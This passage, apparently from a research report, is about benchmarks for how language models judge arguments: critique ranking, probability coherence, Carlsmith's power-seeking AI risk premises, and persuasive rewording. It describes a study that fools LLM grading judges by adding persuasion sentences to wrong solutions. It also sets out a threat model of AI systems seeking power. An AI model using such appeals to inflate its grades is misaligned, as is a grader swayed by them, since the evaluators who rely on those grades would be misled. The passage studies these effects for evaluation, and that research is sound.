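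Claude Opus 4 nearly identified this. It correctly described the premise about her belief as "grammatically descriptive", but then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy. It seems to have matched the critique to a familiar objection without checking that the objection applied. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Showing models a few rated examples first made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

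### Measuring how well a model ranks critiques

To compare models with experts, the researchers mainly use the *weighted pairwise ranking error*. It takes every pair of critiques of the same position and checks whether the model prefers the same one as the expert. Let *r* be the expert's overall rating, *m* the model's, and let the expert prefer critique *i* to critique *j*. The loss for the pair is

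- 0 if mᵢ > mⱼ,
- (rᵢ − rⱼ) / 2 if mᵢ = mⱼ,
- rᵢ − rⱼ if mᵢ < mⱼ.

The error is the loss averaged over the pairs for each position, then over positions. Reversing the order of two critiques that the expert rated almost equally adds little to the error, while preferring a terrible critique to an excellent one adds a lot.

Suppose an expert rates three critiques of the bus argument. The expert gives 0.40 to the one about drivers' hours, 0.30 to the claim that higher fares caused the fall in ridership, and 0 to a complaint that the issue is complex. Model A rates them 0.60, 0.70 and 0.20, in that order. Model B rates them 0.60, 0.50 and 0.80.

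| Pair | Expert's difference | Model A's loss | Model B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers' hours and fares | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Drivers' hours and complexity | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Fares and complexity | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.267 | 0.033 | 0.233 |

Model A's only mistake is to rank the two good critiques in the wrong order, while Model B rates the empty complaint above both of them. Random ratings would get each pair wrong half the time, for an expected error of about 0.133, so Model B does worse than chance.

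All three of Model A's ratings are too high, but the ranking error doesn't penalize this. The researchers intended that. Most critiques in the dataset are poor, so a measure based on absolute ratings would reward a model for generally giving low ratings. If they used squared differences instead, only a few of the best models would beat a rule that gave every critique the dataset's average rating, a little over 0.3.

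But a model can avoid any ranking loss on the Aunt Dahlia critiques while still being badly wrong about one of them. If Claude Opus 4 had given the correct critique 0.95, its 0.9 for the mistaken one would have cost it nothing. The researchers therefore use a second measure, a weighted average of the differences between the model's ratings and the expert's. For a reasonably clear critique it is

0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

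where each term stands for the absolute difference between the two ratings. For the mistaken critique, Claude Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 on the overall rating, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, and agreed on the rest. Its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, about three times its average of 0.242 over the dataset.

### How the 2025 models did

The ranking errors below are measured against Cooper's ratings on 856 pairs of critiques from 255 positions. Lower is better, and most margins of error are about 0.02.

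| Model | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |

Random ratings have an average error of half the average difference between two critiques, so that difference must be about 0.35. GPT-5's error of 0.080 is about 23% of it. This means that GPT-5 ranked about 23% of pairs in the wrong order, weighted by the size of the difference between the two critiques, compared with 50% for random ratings. The lowest-scoring models, such as GPT-4.1 nano, did no better than chance.

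Extended reasoning made little difference. The researchers compared ten pairs of models with and without it, and it reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and left it unchanged in one. The error fell by at most 0.015 and rose by at most 0.014. The prompt told every model to think step by step, so the comparison is between ordinary written reasoning and the longer kind that developers train models to do. The researchers guess that developers train this skill mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. More reasoning did clearly help on the proofs in *Hard2Verify*.

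### How far the experts agreed

A model cannot be expected to match the experts more closely than they match each other. On the second measure, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on the 209 critiques both had rated, while GPT-5's differed from Cooper's by 0.208 on the same critiques. Two other raters also came closer to Cooper's ratings than GPT-5 did.

To see what discussion adds, four experts independently rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. Raters were supposed to change a rating only because of a point about the critique itself, not just because others disagreed. Before the discussion, each expert's ratings differed from the average final rating by 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards, they differed by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's ratings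 differed by 0.169, more than any expert's had before the discussion.

The final average includes each expert's own revised ratings, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it is. Both discussion and individual rechecking helped. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, and this alone reduced her difference from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She had model judgements available while doing so but felt that they added little. Designers with a small budget could therefore start by having each rater recheck their own ratings.

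Most of the large disagreements arose because the raters read the texts differently or had different standards for how much detail a critique needs. They ended within 0.3 of each other on the vast majority of these disagreements. In one case, they agreed closely on a critique's strength but held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right, as the researchers' thesis predicts.

Three disagreements remained large. One was over a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Four raters gave it overall ratings of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70, partly because they disagreed about whether the objection was "priced in", meaning that anyone making the proposal would already have considered it. An objection to the bus argument that said only that minibuses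 might have other drawbacks would also be priced in, since the supporter surely knows that.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found similar results for proposals for AI safety research, which also have no answer key. Researchers compared proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The study kept 92 pairs on which the researchers were confident. Human researchers agree with the resulting labels an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Keeping only confident judgements makes labels more reliable, but it also removes close calls, which are common when two premises are almost equally doubtful.

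### Scores since then

The dataset has grown and is now called LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. By August 2026 it had 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, as Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. According to the research group Epoch AI, the headline score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because experts disagree, a perfect judge would score only about 85. The best models were well below that in August, but Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that they will start to approach it in about a year.

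Claude Opus 5 led the wider index with 73.6. LMCA makes up 60% of that score. The rest comes from a test of whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent and a test of decision theory, on which the best models are already close to perfect.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports newer results on the original ranking error. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.050 with written reasoning and 0.065 without it. These scores suggest a substantial improvement over GPT-5's 0.080, but the comparison is rough because the evaluation was small and averaged several answers per critique. Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller model, scored 0.100 with reasoning and 0.108 without it.

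The same experiment showed a bias that matters whenever one model grades another. Among critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the untrained Qwen model rated 29% of the model-written ones at 0.9 or higher, compared with only 10% of the human-written ones. One possible explanation is that the model overrates fluent, confident prose. Another is that the dataset's creators had deliberately selected model-written critiques that judges overrate. After further training on a few hundred expert ratings, the model rated none of these poor critiques that highly.

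*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, September 2026) reused the data to check whether training models to avoid large gambles had damaged their judgement of arguments. On 747 critiques written by people, the Gemma 4 models had losses on the second measure of 0.355 (12 billion parameters) and 0.318 (31 billion) before this training, which made no measurable difference. GPT-5's average on that measure was 0.211, but Dhoot and colleagues had to write their own prompt for the seven ratings and warn that their scores are not comparable with the original ones. The results are therefore little evidence of how much the best models have improved since 2025.

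### One main rater and telltale style

The ranking errors in the original paper measure agreement with one person, Cooper. Her ratings seem careful, but she sometimes differed from all the other raters. For example, one critique targets the position that lack of money doesn't reduce freedom because only active interference by other people can. The critique compares somebody born without legs with somebody whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it would be odd to call only one of them free to walk. Cooper gave it 0.35, while three other raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. A model that agreed with the majority would have lost points. Cooper also rechecked her ratings where they differed most from those of the strongest models, which could have pulled some of them towards the models' ratings. The current score uses the average of several raters, which reduces the influence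 of one person's intuitions, but most critiques in the original set have only one rater.

Style is a more serious problem, because a model could do well by recognising who wrote a critique without following its argument. Model-written critiques in the dataset tend to be weak, and the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. The raters did not see where a critique came from but could often tell, so the same cues may have influenced their labels. The Qwen model kept its improvement when the experimenters reworded the critiques, so it had not just memorised the original phrasing. Cues that survive rewording, such as length or the number of examples, could still have helped it.

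The ranking error also depends on only the 279 of 442 positions that had at least two rated critiques, and many of those had only bad ones. A model learns nothing useful for the council from choosing between two poor objections, and its score on such pairs is mostly noise. Cooper and colleagues regard the shortage of positions with both good and bad critiques as a problem for this measure.

### From rating a critique to finding the premise

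A model that rates a critique doesn't have to find the weak premise, because the critic has already proposed one. Recognising a good objection is probably easier than thinking of one, as with the options in an LSAT question. A model could agree with the experts about the critique of drivers' hours and still fail to question P3 when given the bus argument without the critique.

Cooper and colleagues describe a direct test in which one model writes a new critique of a position and another rates it after seeing the rubric and the existing critiques with their expert ratings. They report that these ratings are fairly accurate, but the index does not yet include a measure of how well models write critiques. Such a rating would also combine two skills, finding the weakest premise and writing a strong critique of whichever premise is chosen. A model can be good at one and bad at the other.

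To separate these skills, designers could number the premises of each position in the existing data and have annotators record which premise each critique attacks. They would use only critiques with a high single-issue rating. A model would then read the position alone and name the premise it doubts most. If experts had rated a critique of that premise highly, this would be good evidence that the model had found a real weakness. If no critique in the dataset attacked that premise, the designers would need a new expert rating before marking the answer wrong.

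## Asking for a probability for each premise and for the whole

Test designers can ask a model how probable each premise is to find out which one it doubts most, without showing it any critiques. If they also ask how probable the whole argument is, they can check whether the answers are consistent without needing an answer key.

### The questions and the checks

For the bus argument, the designers would ask for the probability of P1, then of P2 supposing P1 is true, and so on up to P4. They would then ask how probable it is that all four premises are true, and how probable the conclusion is. It also helps to ask for the probability of the conclusion first supposing all four premises are true, then supposing at least one is false. Each question needs a new conversation, because a model with access to its earlier answers could pass the check just by multiplying them.

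The table shows two invented sets of answers.

| Question | Coherent answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| P2, given P1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| P3, given P1 and P2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| P4, given P1–P3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P1–P4 all true | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Conclusion, if all four are true | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Conclusion, if at least one is false | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conclusion | 0.45 | 0.75 |

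The first check is whether the probability given for all four premises together is no higher than any of the first four answers. The incoherent set fails because 0.65 is higher than the 0.60 for P2. The second check is whether that probability equals the product of the first four answers, about 0.385, apart from rounding. The incoherent set fails this check too, because 0.65 is about 0.27 too high. An answer of 0.50 would pass the first check but fail the second.

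The probability of the conclusion is a weighted average of the two figures above it in the table, so an answer of 0.75 is inconsistent with the rest.

Both sets of answers contain the same doubts about the individual premises, so they rank the premises identically. Incoherence shows that at least one answer is wrong, but the wrong one could be the answer about the whole argument. Incoherence is a reason to trust the ranking less, but the designers still need other evidence to judge whether the ranking is right.

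A model can make the same mistake in words. Each premise of the bus argument is probably true, but it is also probable that at least one is false. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests whether models wrongly infer that two claims are probably both true because each is probable. It illustrates the error with the lottery paradox, in which each ticket in a large lottery will probably lose but some ticket will win.

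### Calibration and coherence

A model is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 0.70 are true, and likewise for other probabilities. Designers need many claims with known answers to measure this. Coherence depends only on how a model's answers relate to each other, so designers can check it on a single argument, even one about a question with no agreed answer, such as free will.

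A coherent model can be badly calibrated. It might give P1 a probability of 0.05 and adjust its other answers to match, even though the town's ticket records confirm P1. A model can also be calibrated on one form of question but give incoherent answers across several forms. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) points out that a test of calibration would not rule out a model giving 0.70 to a claim and 0.60 to its negation.

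Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, describe an even simpler way to be calibrated without being informative. Suppose 70% of the premises in a test are true, and a model gives every premise a probability of 0.70. A common measure of calibration error sorts the answers into bins by confidence and calculates

error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (a_b − c_b)² )

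where n_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, N is the total number of answers, a_b is the share of claims in the bin that are true, and c_b is the average confidence in that bin. All this model's answers fall into one bin, where a_b and c_b are both 0.70, so its error is zero. But its answers give no reason to doubt P2 more than P1.

This model could still identify the right premise, because multiplying its constant doubt of 0.30 by each premise's centrality would rank P3 first among the stated premises, as the original figures do. The designers should therefore also measure *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. A model that gives every claim the same probability scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The product check could also detect the problem if the model gave 0.70 to all four premises being true, since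 that is far above the product of its four answers, 0.24.

### Confidence in two-step questions

Matta and colleagues tested coherence with factual questions that take two steps to answer. A model asked which river runs through the city where Mozart was born, for example, would have to identify Salzburg and then name its river. Its confidence in the final answer should equal its confidence in the first answer multiplied by its confidence in the second assuming the first is right.

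The main experiments used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a fairly small open-weight model, and measured its confidence in three ways:

- *Stated confidence:* the model answers, then states the probability that its answer is correct.
- *Token probability:* the researchers ask the model whether its answer is true or false, and compare the probabilities it assigns to those two words.
- *Repeated sampling:* the model answers the question 16 times, and its confidence in an answer is the share of replies that have the same meaning.

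The table shows the average gap between confidence in the whole and the product of the premise probabilities, along with calibration error and discrimination on a separate set of factual questions.

| Measure of confidence | Gap from the product | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.060 | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Token probability | 0.268 | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.257 | 0.251 | 0.825 |

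With repeated sampling, the model was also more confident in the whole answer than in the second step alone on 31% of the questions, even though the researchers had supplied the correct answer to the first step. The whole answer can be right only if the second step is right, so Matta and colleagues count these cases as violations of probability theory.

Some of them may be reasonable changes of mind. A model that wrongly believes Mozart was born in Vienna might answer "the Danube" all 16 times, then become less sure when told the city is Salzburg. Chance could account for others, since 16 replies give only a rough estimate of confidence. The researchers acknowledge that the measure also assumes a model's replies vary because it is uncertain. The questions about the bus argument avoid the first problem because the claims stay the same throughout.

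Further tests suggest that calibration can improve while coherence gets worse. A version of Llama-3.1-70B with extra training on human feedback had a calibration error of 0.325, compared with 0.365 for the original. But its gap from the product was 15% larger, and its discrimination fell from 0.591 to 0.498, no better than guessing. Telling the smaller Llama-3-8B to think step by step improved both calibration and coherence, reducing its average gap from 0.244 to 0.144.

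### Why confidence near 1 looks coherent

Stated confidence had by far the smallest gap from the product, but the worst calibration and discrimination. The model gave nearly everything a probability close to 1, so the product was also close to 1. Similarly, a model that gave a probability of 1 to each premise of the bus argument and to all four together would pass both checks, but its answers couldn't be used to rank the premises.

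Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, found the same clustering when Qwen3-8B judged answers to trivia questions. The model gave so many wrong answers a confidence near 1 that no cut-off could reject most of them and still keep a useful number of right ones.

If exactly one answer to a question is right, a model's confidence in the possible answers should add up to 1. In experiments by Matta and colleagues, the totals for stated confidence differed from 1 by about 5 on average. Wang and Stengel-Eskin think a model tends to accept a claim it knows little about because the claim is in the prompt. In their tests, Qwen3-8B's total confidence across the possible answers was higher, on average, for questions it got wrong. A premise on an obscure subject could therefore get a high probability just because it appears in the argument.

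Their remedy is to divide the model's confidence in a claim by its total confidence in that claim and its rivals. Suppose a model gives 0.80 to P3, the claim that minibuses would carry the same passengers for less money, and 0.60 each to the claims that they would cost the same and that they would cost more. The total is 2, so the corrected probability of P3 is 0.40. Combined with repeated sampling, this method had a calibration error 0.077 and 0.092 lower than the best alternative on two sets of trivia questions. Designers should also record the original total, because the corrected figures add up to 1 even when the model's answers were incoherent.

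A simpler test asks for the probabilities of a claim and its negation, which should add up to 1. Li and colleagues used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For each label X, they asked whether the label was X and, separately, whether it was not X. They mainly tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers with probabilities instead of text. Its sums were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen3.8-27B's were off by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities, and by 0.293 when the researchers took them from the probabilities of its first word. With the first-word method, it leaned towards "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The way the probabilities are obtained can therefore affect the result as much as the choice of model.

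The researchers also asked Jev every question twice to see how much its answers varied by chance. Its violations were about five times as large as this variation would explain. Designers could likewise set a tolerance for the product check by asking each question twice and measuring the variation.

### Tests of the conjunction rule

Psychologists have long studied how people break the rule that a whole is no more probable than any of its parts. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read a description of a woman named Linda that suggested she was a feminist. They tended to rate "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", a mistake called the *conjunction fallacy*. A model would make the same mistake about the bus argument if it gave a higher probability to "ridership fell because routes were badly placed" than to "ridership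 fell".

Models have probably read the Linda problem many times, so it is a poor test. In an example from *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o1 received an altered version of the problem and answered the original one.

Testing a model on a familiar example can be misleading. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev a classic conjunction problem 500 times, and it was right every time. On an adapted version it was wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%. The researchers then wrote 30 new scenarios, and Jev chose the wrong option in 54% of its answers. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. In two others, reversing the order of the options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. Repeating a single question hundreds of times is therefore a poor way to predict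 how a model will do on a different argument.

General-purpose models do better on this rule. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. But a model that passes the conjunction test may still be incoherent in other ways. All five models failed 28% to 33% of checks that a probability moves in a consistent direction as a "dose" in the question increases.

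GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule more often in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), where it judged how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states, and combinations of states, in the 2020 US election. It broke the rule in 18.8% of its judgements about combinations, compared with 58.5% for people. Its instructions were to play the part of a human participant and give its first impression, which may have increased its error rate.

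When GPT-5 estimated each candidate's chance of winning a single state, its two probabilities added up to almost exactly 1. This is weaker evidence of coherence than it seems, because the researchers asked these six questions first and let the model see its last seven answers. It could have subtracted its probability for Trump from 1 to get the one for Biden.

### Asking separately and asking for several estimates

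Jhang (2026) compared separate questions with joint ones in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. In one item, Tomasz hikes on weekends and keeps a notebook of birds. The models judged how likely he was to drive a long-haul truck, to belong to a birdwatching club, to do both, and to do at least one.

The main measure was the probability that both statements were true minus the probability of the less likely one. This difference should never be above zero. Its average over 20 such profiles was slightly higher when the models judged the statements in separate conversations than when they judged them together, by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 3.3 to 3.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, depending on its reasoning setting. Even with separate questions, the averages for Sonnet 5.5 and the higher setting of Gemini were below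 zero. Separate questions are the stricter test because a joint question makes the relation between the statements easier to see.

Jhang also tested whether it helps to ask for five weighted estimates instead of one. For the statement that Tomasz drives a truck *and* belongs to the club, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2% as a single answer and five estimates that averaged 1.9%. The five-estimate format had no confirmed effect on the conjunction results and mixed effects elsewhere. When models estimated the probability of an outcome after being told it had happened, the format moved gpt-oss-120b's answers about 11 points further from 100% but Sonnet 5.5's about 4 points closer. Designers have little reason to adopt this format without first testing it on the model they use.

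### The multiple-stage objection

The product of many probabilities can be small even if each one is fairly high. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that this makes the method misleading. In his main example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a probability of 50%, which multiply to about 2%. By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but the chance on prediction markets was 74%.

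Yudkowsky says that people who use this method tend to make three mistakes:

- They do not update enough on the earlier stages. If Trump has passed four of them, he is probably a stronger candidate than Silver thought, so he is more likely to pass the fifth. Even people who know they should take this into account find it hard to adjust far enough.
- They overlook other routes to the outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth.
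- They avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. If the right figure for each of ten stages is 0.98, the product is 0.82. If a cautious forecaster says 0.90 each time, it is 0.35.

A sceptic can exploit the third mistake by adding more stages. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method.

The Trump example is slightly less damaging than it looks. By March, traders knew much more than that Trump had passed four stages, so part of the gap between 25% and 74% reflects other news. Yudkowsky himself accepts that a low probability may have been reasonable in August.

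Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that people frozen after death will be revived by future technology. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replies that each of his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier steps, and that he left out other routes because he thought them far less likely. He agrees that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps having succeeded, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. But he thinks the method is useful because it makes people consider each step, and says it works well for estimating how many people will complete a process with several stages. That example gives the method only modest support, because a business can usually measure how many people complete each stage, and nobody can make such measurements for cryonics.

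The product rule is a theorem, so the dispute is about whether people, or models, can supply good numbers for it. Designers can test for the third mistake by splitting a premise. Suppose a model gives P3 as a whole a probability of 0.75. Asked separately, it gives 0.80 to the claim that minibuses would carry the same passengers, and 0.80 to the claim that they would then cost less. The product is 0.64, so the implied probability that P3 is false has risen from 0.25 to 0.36 only because the designer split the premise.

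### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2022) applied this method to a real and much-debated argument that by 2070, AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future). The argument is about systems that can plan, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or persuasion. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

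| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
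| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 5% is the probability that all six premises are true. Carlsmith notes that a catastrophe of this kind could also happen if one of them is false, and would add a percentage point or two to allow for that. He says he would be much less worried if he learned that any one of the premises was false, so each is fairly central. Premises 3 and 5 are tied as the least probable, so a test that used his figures should accept either as the weakest premise.

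Carlsmith responds to the multiple-stage objection by arguing that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is only mild reassurance, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six and tried to keep his figures consistent. His results ranged from about 1% with low estimates throughout to about 40% with high ones.

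In May 2022, about a year after first publishing the report, Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate was now above 10%. The note does not give new figures for the premises. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 80% would double the original product, but so would raising premises 3 and 5 to about 57% each. So when a person or a model gives only a new total, we can't tell which premises' probabilities changed.

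The reviewers Carlsmith lists in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) disagreed widely. One of them, Nate Soares, wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's estimate of 5% was much too low, and put the risk above 77%. Another, the philosopher Christian Tarsney, gave the six premises 55%, 80%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 80%, for a total of 3.5%. His total is close to Carlsmith's, but his least probable premise is the fourth, to which Carlsmith gave 65%. Comparing only the totals would miss this disagreement, which a test of the weakest premise should detect.

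In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland argues that Carlsmith's list of steps to a catastrophe may bias readers towards low estimates of the risk. One could instead ask what it would take to reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that also requires several steps, multiplying their probabilities could make safety look improbable. Test designers could check a model for this bias by asking it about both framings.

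David Thorstad, another of the reviewers, has since located the weak point in the *instrumental convergence thesis*, roughly the idea that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for power-seeking AI needs a strong form of this thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version. The thesis is not one of Carlsmith's six premises, but it would mainly support premises 3 and 4. A model that only assigned probabilities to the six premises could register this doubt by giving one of them a lower probability, but readers would not learn the reason unless the model explained the figure.

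## Rewording the argument to make it more persuasive

A model that doubts P3 in a plainly worded argument may overlook its weakness if the supporter writes more persuasively. Designers can test for this by giving the model the same premises in plain and in persuasive wording and comparing its answers. They need sound arguments as well as flawed ones to tell whether persuasive wording makes the model accept more arguments of every kind or makes it worse at telling good arguments from bad.

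### Four versions of one argument

The designers need to write a flawed and a sound version of each argument, each in both plain and persuasive wording, which makes four versions. The flawed version of the bus argument is the supporter's original, which gives no figures for P3. In the sound version, the supporter reports a year-long trial in which minibuses carried the same passengers for less money and the passengers were as satisfied as before.

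The model reads each version in a new conversation and gives a verdict and a location. The right answers depend on the evidence, not the wording. If the trial raises P3's probability from 0.75 to 0.95, its weighted doubt falls from about 0.24 to about 0.05. If the other figures stay the same, P2 then has the most weighted doubt of the stated premises.

Suppose a model rejects the plain flawed version because of P3, the weakest premise. If it accepts the persuasive version but still names P3 as the weakest premise, the rewording has made it judge the flaw less serious. If it rejects the persuasive version but names P2 instead, the rewording has made it misidentify the weakest premise.

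A persuasive version of P3 might read:

- P3 (persuasive): As transport professionals will readily confirm, a demand-responsive microtransit solution would unquestionably carry the same passengers for less.

"Demand-responsive microtransit" is jargon for on-demand minibuses. The sentence also sounds more confident and appeals to authority. But it contains no figures and names no expert, so it should hardly reduce a careful reader's doubt.

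### Checking that only the wording changed

Rewording a claim can easily change its meaning by accident. Suppose the designers had written that the minibuses would "deliver equivalent ridership at a lower operating cost". Equivalent ridership means the same number of passengers, who could be different people, and operating cost leaves out the price of the minibuses. Both changes make P3 more likely to be true, so a model would be right to doubt it less.

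Appeals to authority are especially awkward because expert opinion is evidence. If the supporter named a transport economist who had studied the town, a reader would have reason to trust P3 more. A claim's source can also weaken it. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave 15 model set-ups a sentence that made some hypothesis more or less likely, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". With the "learned" wording, the models' probabilities moved in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average. The "someone said" wording reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups, which is reasonable because hearsay is weaker evidence. In at least seven set-ups, however, the probabilities also moved in the wrong direction more often with the "someone said" wording, which is harder to justify.

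A model used to reword the argument will probably change it in other ways too. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) found that models asked to improve arguments shortened them, used longer words and merged sentences, and that the results were more persuasive and coherent overall. Merging P3 and P4 into one sentence could make it unclear which one the tested model doubts, and shortening the argument could remove a condition that made a premise plausible.

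Designers can check whether rewording has changed the premises by asking people who haven't seen the original argument to list the premises of the persuasive version in plain language. Other people then compare their list with the original premises and mark any claim that has become stronger, weaker or more specific. If raters would give a premise a different probability or centrality after the rewrite, the designers should correct the wording or change the label.

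A neutral paraphrase is a useful control, because a model's answers may vary with any change of wording. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to paraphrase a text but keep "the same level of persuasion". If a neutral paraphrase of the bus argument changes which premise the model picks as weakest as often as the persuasive version does, persuasion is not the cause. The designers should also ask readers whether the persuasive version is more persuasive.

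### Persuading a mathematics grader

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to wrong solutions without changing the mathematics. They took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks, had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, and had people check them. Fourteen models then graded the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without the added sentences.

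The researchers give detailed results for four of the judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Qwen2.5 models. Each technique has 24 results, one for each judge on each benchmark. The last column of the table averages all 24 changes in score, and the column before it averages only the increases.

| Technique | What the added sentence suggests | Cases where the score rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change in all 24 |
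|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge has approved similar reasoning before | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | The writer's effort deserves recognition | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | A model that values logic will agree | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | A mathematics expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge is expert enough to see the solution's merits | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
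| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | The writer worked in difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

The largest rise from a single technique was 8.0%, when the appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5's average score on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining techniques had a larger effect. Consistency and identity together raised the scores from Qwen2.5-14B by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark.

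These changes are small, and the scores were already much too high. Without the added sentences, the four judges gave the wrong solutions an average of 2.6 to 4.4 points out of 5, depending on the judge and benchmark. The judges' failure to notice the errors inflated the scores more than the added sentences did.

Bigger models were not reliably harder to persuade. Hwang and colleagues also tried two remedies with Qwen2.5-14B. Telling it to ignore attempts at persuasion helped against only some techniques. Asking it to explain its reasoning tended to make matters worse, because its explanations often repeated the persuasive language. All 14 models used as judges are now old, and the study doesn't show how current models would respond.

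### Becoming more lenient or becoming a worse judge

All the solutions in that study were wrong, so the higher scores could have two explanations. The judges may have become more generous to every solution, or they may have become less able to tell right from wrong. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these effects by comparing how often a judge rejects flawed items and sound ones:

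d′ = z(F) − z(S)

c = ½ [ z(F) + z(S) ]

Here F is the share of flawed items that the judge rejects, and S is the share of sound items it rejects. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. d′ also measures discrimination, here between flawed and sound items, and c is the judge's *criterion*, which is lower for a more lenient judge.

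The table shows an invented judge's results with plain wording and three ways in which persuasive wording could change them.

| Result | Flawed rejected | Sound rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Persuasive wording, judge more lenient | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | −0.58 |
| Persuasive wording, judge less discriminating | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
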